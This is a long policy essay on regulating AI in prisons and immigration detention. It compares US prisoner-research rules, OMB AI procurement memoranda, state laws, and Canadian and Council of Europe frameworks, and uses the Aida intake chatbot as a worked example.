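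After the board approves a study, the research institution certifies to HHS that the board has fulfilled its duties, and an HHS office checks that the study fits a category. According to the Institute of Medicine, this step added three to four weeks on average, and the office handled about 408 studies between January 2000 and October 2005, disapproving only six. The low number of disapprovals does not prove the rules were lenient, because researchers had little reason to submit a study that plainly fitted no category. The length of the delay is more useful for judging whether to apply the rules to AI. The board's own review also takes time, but another month is a small delay for a classification system that a state may use for years.

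### Private money and the FDA's abandoned rule

Subpart C did not cover drug trials that companies paid for themselves. The FDA could regulate those trials because it decides what evidence it will accept from a company that wants to sell a drug or medical device. In May 1980 it issued a rule extending similar protections to those trials, due to take effect in June 1981.

The FDA gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1980), the US government's official journal. It adopted the National Commission's finding that the prison environment is "inherently coercive". It also applied the commission's requirement of a compelling reason to use prisoners in research that would not help them, and found none. Other countries developed drugs without testing them on prisoners, and nobody who commented on the draft had shown that companies could not find other subjects.

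Several commenters accused the FDA of taking away prisoners' right to take part in research. The agency accepted that prisoners would lose a source of income but thought that protecting them clearly outweighed this loss. A group of prisoners then sued. The FDA postponed the rule and eventually settled the case by suspending the rule indefinitely. The agency explained that so few prisoners in so few prisons were taking part in such research that defending the rule in court was not worth the expense. The government later deleted the suspended rule from the federal code.

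A vendor that tests an AI medical device on prisoners with its own money may have to follow the FDA's general research rules, but the FDA has no special rules for prisoners. Even the general rules don't cover most prison AI, such as risk scores, because it is not a medical product. The FDA's 1980 rule on prisoner research, which did not survive, would not have covered it either.

Requiring a compelling reason to test AI on prisoners would still be useful. A company developing a chatbot for depression can try it first on people outside prison, who can stop using it. A tool that interviews new prisoners about where they should be housed is harder to test outside prison, so its developer would have a better reason to involve prisoners early.

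### Protection that shuts prisoners out

The Jackson prisoners' objection has grown stronger since 1975. Nancy Dubler and Victor Sidel wrote in 1989 that the regulations had virtually eliminated biomedical research in prisons and jails, and believed that this was the aim. In 1997, when clinical trials could give patients early access to new drugs, New York had an estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV, more than any other prison system. Eight of them were in trials, fewer than one in a thousand. Subpart C was probably not the only cause of the low enrollment, since one survey found that 22 states banned biomedical research on prisoners outright.

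The same could happen with AI. Carlson reports in *Could AI Improve Health Care for Incarcerated People?* that the physician Lawrence Haber believes AI could give prisoners more access to health care and improve its quality. If he is right, a review process that takes years, or that forbids anything outside a fixed list, would do prisoners real harm.

The Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed Subpart C, and published its report in 2007, thought the fixed list was a large part of the problem. Prisoner research is forbidden unless it fits a category, so HHS officials would turn down a study that fitted none even if it seemed beneficial. The committee preferred the approach in Subpart D, the federal rules for research on children, where the requirements rise with the risk:

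- If a study poses no more than minimal risk, the board checks consent, privacy and precautions against harm.
- If the risk is greater but the child may benefit directly, the benefit must justify the risk and the balance must be at least as good as that of the alternatives.
- If the child has no prospect of benefit, the risk may be only slightly above minimal, and the study must promise vital knowledge about the child's condition.
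- The health secretary can approve other important studies after consulting experts and the public.

Under a scheme like this, an AI maths tutor on a prison tablet would pass review quickly. A bedroom camera that measures a patient's pulse would have to be at least as good for the patient as checks by a nurse, after accounting for its risks. A violence score would face the hardest review, because its only effect on the person scored may be a move to a stricter wing. A prison could fairly reply that a more accurate score also moves some people to lower security and protects others from assault, but the prison would have to show that the score is more accurate.

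HHS did not adopt the committee's preferred approach. When it amended Subpart C in October 2024, it kept the four categories and the limit to research that HHS conducts or supports. But the current text lets some studies that are exempt from the general research rules include prisoners, whereas in 2007 none of those exemptions applied to research involving prisoners.

More recent advice for researchers treats excluding prisoners from research as a harm. The University of Southampton's *Conducting Ethical Health Research in Prisons*, international guidance from January 2026, tells researchers to balance protecting prisoners against their right to take part. Its contributors argue that leaving prisoners out of health research distorts the findings and denies them the resulting improvements in care. They also want people who have been in prison to help choose the research questions and interpret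 the answers, though they admit that they could not afford to include them in every meeting about the guidance. The guidance does not cover psychiatric institutions or migration detention centres.

The exclusion objection is strongest when the rules keep prisoners from something they want. Much prison AI is something they do not want. Prisoners at Jackson, for example, were not complaining of being excluded from risk scoring. Delaying a surveillance or classification system mostly burdens the institution, although prisoners may also be worse off if the system would have prevented violence.

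### Where the rules stop

A proposal to apply these rules to AI faces two limits, one of which is that coverage depends on which agency funds the research. When the Institute of Medicine reported in 2007, 17 federal agencies followed the Common Rule, the general federal rules for research on people. Only HHS, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration had also adopted Subpart C, which adds protections for prisoners. The Justice Department, an obvious source of grants for studying prison technology, had not. Its Bureau of Prisons had written its own rules, but they covered only research on federal prisoners, who made up less than 10% of people behind bars. The advisory subcommittee concluded that Subpart C's protections did not reach most research involving prisoners.

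The rules are also limited to research, defined as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge, which can include testing and evaluation. A prison that tries out a system only to decide whether to keep it is not trying to produce knowledge for anyone else, so the rules generally don't cover its trial. The table applies the coverage that the Institute of Medicine described to five imaginary cases.

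| Use of an AI suicide-screening tool | Does Subpart C apply? |
|---|---|
| A university studies it in a state prison with HHS money | Yes |
| The university does the same study with the vendor's money | Only if the university has chosen to extend the rules |
| The Justice Department pays for the study | Not automatically, though the Common Rule applies |
| Researchers study it in a federal prison without HHS money | Not directly, but the Bureau of Prisons' own rules apply |
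| A state prison switches it on for every new arrival | No, because this is not research |

The last case affects the most people and gets the least scrutiny. The definition of research also gives prisons a reason not to evaluate their AI, because a state may need a review board's approval if it evaluates a system carefully and plans to publish the results, but not if it installs the same system and never checks it. Federal policy on AI purchasing does not close this gap, because it exempts some pilots from its safeguards.

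There are still good reasons to distinguish research from ordinary care. Review boards exist to stop researchers from sacrificing a subject's interests to the search for knowledge, a danger that ordinary care does not normally carry. But many uses of AI in custody are not ordinary care either. A classification score, for example, serves the institution first. If a vendor also uses prisoners' data to improve a product it sells elsewhere, its purpose looks much like a researcher's.

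The Southampton guidance partly gets around the definition, because its contributors recommend that people who evaluate services in prisons follow it even when they don't need formal ethical approval. A prison evaluating an AI health tool could do this now, but it isn't required to. The Center for Justice Innovation's *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, a November 2026 brief on chatbots for people in the justice system, warns that reliance on these tools is growing faster than the standards that should govern them.

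### Putting Aida through the seven findings

Aida, the chatbot that interviews people on arrival, is an example of what a review would involve. Its maker, Vant4ge, sells it as a replacement for staff interviewers. Aida asks questions in a female voice, records every word, looks for inconsistencies and produces a transcript with a summary. It also runs "veracity checks" that compare a prisoner's answers with known data, and flags people who may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. Eiger and colleagues report that Vant4ge markets the interviews as a way to inform decisions on education and job programmes, housing, supervision, sentencing and parole. They could not establish which AI model Aida uses, how prisoners consent, or whether a person or Aida makes the final decision.

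It is unclear how many prisons use Aida. Correctional News' *Vant4ge, Guidehouse Partner on AI-Enabled Modernization for Public Safety, Human Services*, an article based on a company press release, reports that in April 2026 Vant4ge joined with the consulting firm Guidehouse to offer its products to public agencies. Corrections officials from Pennsylvania and Utah discussed AI interviews alongside Vant4ge staff in the IJIS Institute's webinar *Beyond the Algorithm*, but their participation does not mean that either state has bought the chatbot.

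Suppose a state prison wanted to introduce Aida and asked a review board to treat the first year as research under Subpart C.

The board would start by looking for a permitted category. One covers studies of prisoners as incarcerated people, but these must involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience, and a bad interview could put someone in the wrong housing unit. The category for practices likely to improve health or well-being looks more promising, because Aida might identify suicidal prisoners whom staff miss. In a paper submitted to the *Journal of Offender Rehabilitation*, Vant4ge argues that prisoners open up more to Aida than to staff because many distrust authority. But telling a chatbot more helps prisoners only if the prison responds well. Eiger and colleagues point out that American prisons often respond to signs of suicidal thinking with long periods in solitary confinement,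 which raises the risk of suicide. To approve the trial in this category, the board would need evidence that people whom Aida interviews end up safer or better placed, and the company's claim about openness is not evidence of that.

The finding on advantages concerns whether the rewards of taking part are too tempting. There is no sign that prisons pay people to talk to Aida, but if the interview is the way into a job programme or a safer housing unit, prisoners could lose a great deal by refusing it. It is unclear what happens to those who refuse.

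A critic could object that the drafters of Subpart C had volunteers in mind and worried that researchers would offer prisoners too much, whereas a prison can order new arrivals to answer questions. The objection is correct about the finding on advantages, which is of little use when nobody has a choice. However, the Common Rule already requires researchers to tell subjects that they may refuse without penalty. A compulsory trial of Aida would normally fail on that ground, and the prison could fix the problem by letting people choose an interview with a member of staff instead. Where an institution can justify making an AI system compulsory, most of the other findings still make sense. The comparison with volunteers outside prison becomes more important, because it lets the board judge whether the risks are acceptable without relying on a prisoner's agreement.

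Free people might not accept Aida's risks. A job applicant might agree to a recorded interview with a chatbot, and could walk out if it went badly. It is harder to imagine the same person letting software check their honesty and pass the result to whoever decides where they sleep and when they go home. Their decision would depend partly on how often Aida's veracity checks wrongly suggest that someone is lying, how often Aida misses a suicidal prisoner or flags one who is not suicidal, how long Vant4ge keeps the transcripts, and whether the company uses them to develop its products. None of this information appears in the public material that Eiger and colleagues describe.

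Selecting prisoners fairly would be quite easy. The prison could draw lots to decide which new arrivals talk to Aida and which to a member of staff. This would also allow a proper comparison between the two. The board would want to know whether officers could send a favoured prisoner to the human interviewer, or a disliked one to the chatbot. How prisons currently decide who gets Aida is not public.

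A spoken interview may suit people who read poorly, but the finding on information concerns what prisoners learn about the study, so the board would need to see the script. A prisoner should know before answering that Aida compares the answers with other records and that the transcript may affect housing or parole. Eiger and colleagues could not tell whether or how prisons explain this.

Aida most clearly fails the rule on parole. The review board needs assurance that parole boards will ignore a prisoner's part in the study, but Vant4ge says Aida can be used to inform parole decisions. The prison would have to keep the trial transcripts away from the parole board altogether. A lawyer might argue that the rule covers only the fact of taking part and lets the parole board read the transcripts, but that would defeat the rule's purpose, because prisoners would still risk a later release by joining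 the study.

The last finding concerns follow-up. A prisoner whom Aida flags as suicidal needs a clinician, and a review board would want to know who responds to alerts at night. Someone serving a short sentence may leave jail before the study ends and still need care. Subpart C refers only to examination and care, so a version for AI should also require the prison to correct the records of anyone the system misjudged. It is unknown whether prisons that use Aida provide follow-up care or correct these records.

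On the public facts, then, a board could not approve Aida as Vant4ge markets it. It might approve a smaller trial in which randomly chosen new arrivals talk to both Aida and a member of staff, and officials base their decisions on the staff interview alone. Researchers could count the errors in each record, so the prison would learn how often Aida is wrong before it affects anyone's housing or release date. The trial would need an exception for suicide alerts, because withholding them would be indefensible, and a clinician should respond to them instead of a custody officer.

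## The case for control through government purchasing rules

A review board could examine Aida only if somebody called the first year a study. A contract is harder to avoid, because a prison that wants Aida has to buy it. Before signing, the prison can ask how often the chatbot wrongly flags people as liars and what Vant4ge does with the transcripts, and it can refuse to buy if the company won't answer. A government can also require all its agencies to ask these questions.

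Purchasing rules apply to ordinary deployment, which research rules don't cover, and they take effect before an AI system is used on anyone in custody. They also rely on the prison system, which has some bargaining power because it can buy elsewhere, an option prisoners don't have. But the product would also ease the prison system's staff shortages, so it may not want to ask the vendor difficult questions.

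The US federal government has fairly detailed rules of this kind. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued two memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025; M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025; M-25-22) governs how they buy it. OMB wrote both for the whole executive branch, so the Bureau of Prisons and ICE follow the same guidance as the Internal Revenue Service and the National Park Service.

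### When a system counts as high-impact

Most of the protection in M-25-21 depends on whether a system is labeled "high-impact." OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. If a system lacks that label, M-25-21 does not require the agency to test it before use or to offer anyone an appeal.

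BRAVO, a Bureau of Prisons tool, predicts misconduct by new arrivals, and its predictions help determine their security level. A prediction is clearly a principal basis for that decision if staff nearly always follow it, but the answer is less clear if they weigh it against a prisoner's age, offence and medical needs, because OMB gives no threshold. Some of OMB's text supports a broad reading, since a decision can have more than one principal basis and human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category. But OMB also notes that AI can form part of a high-impact process without its own output being a principal basis. In M-25-22, OMB paraphrases the definition as "the primary basis", which an agency that wanted fewer high-impact systems would prefer because only one basis can be primary.

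OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact. Those closest to custody are:

- risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, and determinations about recidivism, sentencing, parole, probation, bail and pretrial detention
- risk assessments of foreign nationals, including for immigration detention
- diagnosis, treatment and risk assessment of patients
- detection of weapons or violence, facial recognition and location tracking in law enforcement
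- security of government buildings

The presumption is weaker than it was under the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024; M-24-10), the memorandum then in force, applied it to any listed use that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. This is close to circular, because an agency must more or less settle the question before the presumption helps to answer it.

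The 2024 list also named "monitoring prisons" and the detection of emotion or deception, which would have covered both call-analysis software and Aida's veracity checks. The 2025 list has neither phrase, and the omission could affect a real purchase. In December 2025 the Federal Bureau of Prisons issued *RFI Artificial Intelligence (AI) Translation* (2025), a request to companies for information about software to transcribe, translate and analyse prisoners' communications and link them with other intelligence. If the bureau did buy such a system, it could argue that an officer who listens to a flagged call acts on the call rather than the flag, though critics could answer that nobody would have listened without the flag.

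The definition of AI leaves a smaller gap. OMB excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote, but includes any system that learns from data, however simple. M-25-21 therefore doesn't cover a classification form on which officials chose the points for each offence, but does cover one whose points were derived from old prison records, even if the two forms look identical to the prisoner.

### The seven minimum practices

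An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Several are qualified in ways that matter more in a prison than in a benefits office.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for likely real-world results and plan for the risks | If it cannot see the code or data, it may query the system or send the vendor test data |
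| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefit, data quality, costs and effects on rights | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance and harmful effects | It sets the schedule |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output | It sets the interval |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe | It needs the fail-safe only "when practicable" |
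| Remedies | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | It does so "when appropriate", and may use an existing appeals process |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they send | It does so "where appropriate" |

The impact assessment is the most useful of these for custody because it requires the agency to compare the system with its current practice. A risk score might predict violence poorly and still be more accurate than a tired intake officer, but an agency cannot know that without comparing them. However, the assessment sets no minimum standard for the system to meet. In 2024 OMB told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Under the 2025 text, an official signs a statement accepting the risk, though the person harmed by an error, such as placement in the wrong housing unit, is more likely to be someone in custody.

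The reviewer is also closer to the institution than the mostly independent board that Subpart C requires. Under M-25-21, the reviewer need only be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, so a colleague from the project manager's own office could qualify.

OMB dropped two further duties in 2025. M-24-10 told agencies to check whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups and to correct disparities that amounted to unlawful discrimination. The newer text directs agencies to document effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce them, which is less specific. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify a person when AI led to an adverse decision about them. OMB kept the appeal requirement but dropped the individual notice. This works badly in custody, because a prisoner who does not know a score exists has no reason to appeal against it.

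### What happened to the opt-out

Under M-24-10, agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to let them "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". OMB wanted the opt-out to be prominent and easy to reach, and thought it especially important where the lack of a human alternative would cause unwarranted harm.

The duty applied only "where practicable" and did not cover AI that an agency used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer, the official responsible for its AI policy, could also waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair or if opting out would place undue hardship on the agency.

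Under the 2024 wording, the Bureau of Prisons would have had to offer people classified with BRAVO a human alternative, argue that one was impracticable, or record a waiver. Assigning a security level is not a criminal investigation, and a human alternative existed, since prisons had classified people for decades without software. Most prisoners might still have had no choice, but the bureau would have had to document the reason.

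The duty took effect on 1 December 2024, and OMB rescinded the whole memorandum on 3 April 2025. Agencies could also ask for extensions of up to a year, so some never had to comply. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares the two memoranda and lists the opt-out among the provisions that were dropped. The texts confirm this, with one exception.

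M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices "where practicable". The agency must also let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out, with enough notice to decide, but only "when possible".

OMB does not say how large or long a pilot may be, so a year at a single prison might qualify. It also does not say who decides whether giving prisoners a choice is possible, so an agency could argue that sorting new arrivals only works if the system sorts everyone. Because M-25-21 contains no opt-out for ordinary use, a prisoner could be free to refuse a system while the agency was still unsure whether it worked, then lose that right once the agency decided to keep it.

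There is a decent argument for exempting pilots, because an agency cannot learn how a system performs in a real prison without running it in one, and requiring full paperwork for a three-week trial might deter officials from running trials at all. But a trial can produce this evidence without affecting anyone's housing or release date, as in the version of the Aida study where staff interviews alone decide. The exclusions in M-24-10 roughly followed this idea, covering tests in controlled conditions and evaluations of possible purchases that the agency was not otherwise using. The 2025 exemption also covers pilots that change what happens to people.

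### Waivers, and an easier way out

Outside a pilot, a chief AI officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system if following the practice would leave people's safety or rights at greater risk on balance, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make the decision in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, and cannot delegate it. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renews it each year and publishes a summary.

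Langevin reads the second ground as broader than its 2024 equivalent, but the sentence that sets out both grounds is word for word the same in M-24-10. The job of the chief AI officers who apply it has changed, however. Under M-24-10 they already had to promote innovation as well as manage risk, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) now describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". This heavier emphasis on advocacy makes a sceptical reading of "unacceptable impediment" less likely. A prison short of officers could describe almost any delay as an impediment to critical operations.

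An agency may not need a waiver if it can decide that a system is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that decision for a use on OMB's list, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasons if it asks. Agencies must still publish a summary. This route is quicker than a waiver and exempts the system from all seven practices at once.

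### What goes into the contract

M-25-22 turns these duties into contract terms. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts once an agency renews them. Before inviting bids, the agency makes an initial judgement about whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses and, when practicable, includes that judgement in the solicitation. It must also tell bidders what documentation they must supply, which should include enough for the impact assessment.

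Agencies must then test products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency must choose its own test data for independent evaluations. OMB adds that this data should resemble what the system handles in actual use and that the vendor should not have access to it, since a vendor that has seen the data can train its product to pass. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to check.

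If the Bureau of Prisons bought Aida on these terms, it would learn much of what a review board would want to know. It could run recorded interviews through the chatbot and count how often the veracity checks were wrong. The contract would also have to bar Vant4ge permanently from using the bureau's non-public data to train commercially available AI, unless the bureau explicitly agreed. M-25-22 requires only the agency's consent, so a prisoner has no say in whether their interview is used to improve the product. The public has no right to the test results either, because OMB requires only that contracts not stop an agency from disclosing them internally.

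Some of the terms that would help most are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features. In a prison, an unannounced update could turn a transcription service into one that scores speakers for aggression.

M-25-22 has a larger gap for outsourced custody, because it does not govern AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing a job for the government. Private companies run many immigration detention centres, as LaSalle Corrections ran Irwin. If ICE pays a company to run a centre and it decides to put AI on its cameras, ICE has bought detention services, not AI. M-25-21 might still apply, because it covers AI that others use "on behalf of" an agency, but ICE would first have to find out about the AI. OMB recognised this problem and told agencies to consider whether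 to make contractors disclose their AI. A disclosure clause seems like the minimum for detention contracts.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, has since added terms for large language models. According to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a guide by the software company Fiddler AI, contracts must require "truth-seeking and ideological neutrality", and an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor fails to comply. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The government can evidently attach a severe penalty to a contract term, but it has not set a comparable one across all agencies for untested risk scores.

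### What the agencies listed

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI each year. The Justice Department, which includes the Bureau of Prisons, listed 315 uses for 2025 and classed 114 as high-impact, according to *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. The bureau's entries included BRAVO and tools that predict reoffending by current prisoners and by sex offenders. Another entry, PATTERN, estimates a federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. It is classed as high-impact, and BRAVO apparently is too.

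The inventory describes PATTERN as agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself, and dates its use from July 2025. But the Justice Department introduced a scoring tool with that name in 2019. Either the department has rebuilt the tool or somebody filled in the form incorrectly. Such a mistake would not be new, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that most AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

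PATTERN has at least one outside check that most custody software lacks. The First Step Act, a 2018 law on federal prisons, requires GAO to keep reviewing how the Justice Department carries it out, and GAO's *Federal Prisons* examines whether the department validated its risk tools. A chief AI officer cannot waive that check because Congress put it in a statute.

The US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners before and during trial, listed a plan to use Amazon's face-matching software to spot duplicate records at intake. It classed the plan as high-impact but left every risk management field blank. The omission is less serious because the system is not yet running.

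The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, published its AI inventory in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and the border agency. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that might have needed the minimum practices, usually because the AI only supported a decision.

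One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that pulls addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that an address is not a principal basis for any decision or action. That is defensible if an officer checks each address and has independent grounds for the arrest, but much less so if the tool produces an old address and officers detain whoever answers the door.

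DHS had used the same reasoning under the Biden rules. It found that an ICE translation tool did not affect rights, partly because ICE would not use it alone for vital materials. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised the finding, pointing out that agents were likely to use the tool to explain people's rights to them and to pass on deadlines. A detainee who misses a deadline because of a bad translation may lose a claim, whatever other materials exist. The principal basis test was therefore already exempting systems before 2025, and restoring M-24-10 would not by itself fix the problem.

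Most of the ICE tools FedScoop describes help officers find or identify people, so they have more to do with how someone enters detention than with what happens inside. The accounts of the Justice and DHS inventories mention no tool for diagnosing or treating people in federal prison or immigration detention, though the inventories may list some that the accounts left out. If ICE's medical staff bought such a tool and its output was a principal basis for care, the health-care category would presumptively cover it.

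### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. A few months before the deadline, many were far from complying. ICE officers had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. ICE classed the app as high-impact, yet in January 2026 it had no finished impact assessment, adequate fail-safe or appeal process. FedScoop found that the FBI had not completed the required risk steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses.

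Several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline. FedScoop reported that month that some added detail about their safeguards and others removed the high-impact label. Removing a label may correct an overcautious decision made in January, but it is also the easiest way to comply. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies unless the agency publishes a good explanation.

The combined inventory for 2025, published soon afterwards, listed 3,611 uses, about twice as many as the year before, from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register of the same data, counts 445 high-impact systems, of which 16 report an appeal process. Around seven in ten agencies gave no answer on each safeguard. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and some of the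 445 systems may not be in use yet. Even so, under 4% of them report an appeal process, which OMB describes as a minimum requirement.

Waivers are also hard to track. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report those they have granted, but Langevin reviewed four agencies' compliance plans and found that DHS had not disclosed whether it had granted any. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC expected to grant none and was still writing its procedure for granting them. Langevin argues more broadly that small agencies lack the staff to do this properly, which seems right but hardly explains the gaps at DHS.

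OMB's rules remained in place through the autumn of 2026, but agencies were loosening their own. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, even though hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If a tool that supports a hiring evaluation is not high-impact, a prison can argue that a tool that supports a classification decision is not either.

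DHS went further in a revised directive, in force since September, that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans, as Lindsey Wilkinson (2026) describes in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the officer cannot waive OMB's minimum practices. But the officer can lift DHS's own ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on improper predictions of "emotional state or future behavior", which may be the directive's most valuable rule for someone in immigration detention.

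### State prisons and county jails

Even full compliance with OMB's rules would not help the large majority of American prisoners, who are in state prisons and local jails, because M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. Michigan's new classification system would clearly be presumed high-impact AI if a federal prison ran it, but OMB has no authority over it. The same gap can affect federal detainees, since ICE holds some people in county jails that buy their own phone and surveillance systems.

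Some states have their own rules. Connecticut's Senate Bill 1103, from 2023, requires an annual inventory of the AI that state agencies use. Since February 2024, agencies have also had to assess whether an AI system would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact before introducing it. Connecticut runs its jails and prisons through a single state department, so the law covers people awaiting trial as well as people serving sentences. But because the assessment is about discrimination, a suicide-screening tool that missed half of all suicidal prisoners could pass if it missed the same share in every group.

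Texas Senate Bill 1964, passed in 2025, provides for minimum standards for buying and using "heightened scrutiny" AI. It covers state agencies and local governments, including the counties that run the jails. The law applies to systems designed to make a consequential decision alone or to be "a controlling factor" in one. That sounds narrower than being a principal basis for one, since a score can be an important reason for a decision without controlling it, and the makers of most risk scores insist that staff are free to depart from them.

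In 2016, before most of these products existed, Santa Clara County in California adopted an ordinance requiring any county department that wants surveillance technology to submit an impact report and a written use policy to the elected board of supervisors, which decides in public. The ordinance does not depend on anyone's view of what counts as a principal basis, and the people who approve the purchase do not work for the jail. It covers only surveillance, so it might not cover a risk score, and county politicians seldom seek prisoners' support. It is still a stronger check on the buyer than anything in M-25-21.

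### Britain and Canada

Britain has concentrated on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the bodies attached to them, to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Each record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Other public bodies, apparently including the NHS trusts that buy bedroom cameras, may take part voluntarily. Miss B could have found out from a published record that her ward had such a camera, but nobody would have been obliged to turn it off.

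Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a system, and to publish the result. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level, much as the Institute of Medicine recommended for research on prisoners. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome, which the US Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring in 2025.

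The directive's definition is the part most worth copying. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker, so a department cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its system only supports staff. DHS usually uses that argument to exempt tools from the minimum practices, and it would fail under this definition. The definition also covers trivial tools, but the directive's four levels keep the paperwork light for those.

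The directive should in principle apply to the Correctional Service of Canada, which holds people serving sentences of two years or more. Provinces run the jails for everyone else, including people awaiting trial, so the directive does not cover those jails, a limit similar to the one in the United States. The directive also gives prisoners no right to opt out, and a department that completes the steps for the highest level and gets the necessary approval may use a system for any purpose.

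## The case for limiting purposes and banning some uses

American purchasing rules, like Canada's directive, control how an agency adopts AI more than what it uses AI for. Subpart C limits purposes, but only for research. Some people want similar limits on everyday AI in custody, so that certain uses are banned whatever procedure an institution follows.

Supporters of limits and bans argue that institutions can waive a procedure or relabel a system to avoid it, as the Department of Homeland Security did with many of ICE's tools. More fundamentally, they argue that some uses would be wrong even if the software worked perfectly. If a camera could read every prisoner's mood without error, testing and appeals would find nothing to correct, but prisoners would still be unable to keep their feelings private.

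### The Council of Europe's purpose test

The most detailed text written for prisons is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Recommendation, adopted in October 2024, contains 30 numbered principles for prison and probation services. Before those principles comes a test of purpose. AI use is legitimate and proportionate "when and if" the technology does the following:

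- contributes to the rehabilitation and reintegration of offenders
- assists prison and probation staff in their work and does not replace them
- helps the criminal justice system, the execution of sentences and the reduction of reoffending

The Recommendation's wording does not settle whether a system must meet every item on its list. The Council of Europe's own summary, *AI in prisons and probation* (2024), takes the strict view that services may use AI "only if they contribute to the rehabilitation of offenders". On that reading, software that analyses prisoners' calls purely to gather intelligence would not be allowed. But the Recommendation also accepts AI for safety, security and good order. A prison that wanted to analyse calls would rely on the last item, and would probably be allowed to do so, because almost anything a prison does helps to execute a sentence.

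The item on staff is harder to evade. Vant4ge sells Aida as a replacement for staff interviewers, and that use would fail the European test if an American prison had to follow it.

### Necessity, human decisions and human contact

A prison with a permitted purpose must still show that the AI is "strictly necessary" and that it is using it in the way that least harms human rights. Security uses should also avoid any negative effect on the privacy and well-being of prisoners and staff. Few surveillance systems could meet that requirement if a court read it literally. The Recommendation's firmest rule is that the use of AI may "under no circumstances" cause intentional physical or mental suffering.

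According to the Council of Europe's draft *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), prisons should keep AI surveillance out of ordinary cells unless there is acute danger of self-harm or violence. If the Recommendation covered psychiatric hospitals, which it does not, this rule would remove round-the-clock cameras from the bedrooms of patients who were not in acute danger, apparently even if they wanted them. Limits on what AI may be used for can therefore override a person's consent as well as an institution's wishes.

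The drafters also advise against devices that immobilise a person on probation by remote control, and they want automatic use "absolutely forbidden". They worry that the devices could be misused, or could malfunction and injure someone. People on probation are not in custody, but both dangers would be at least as great inside a prison, where fewer outsiders would notice them.

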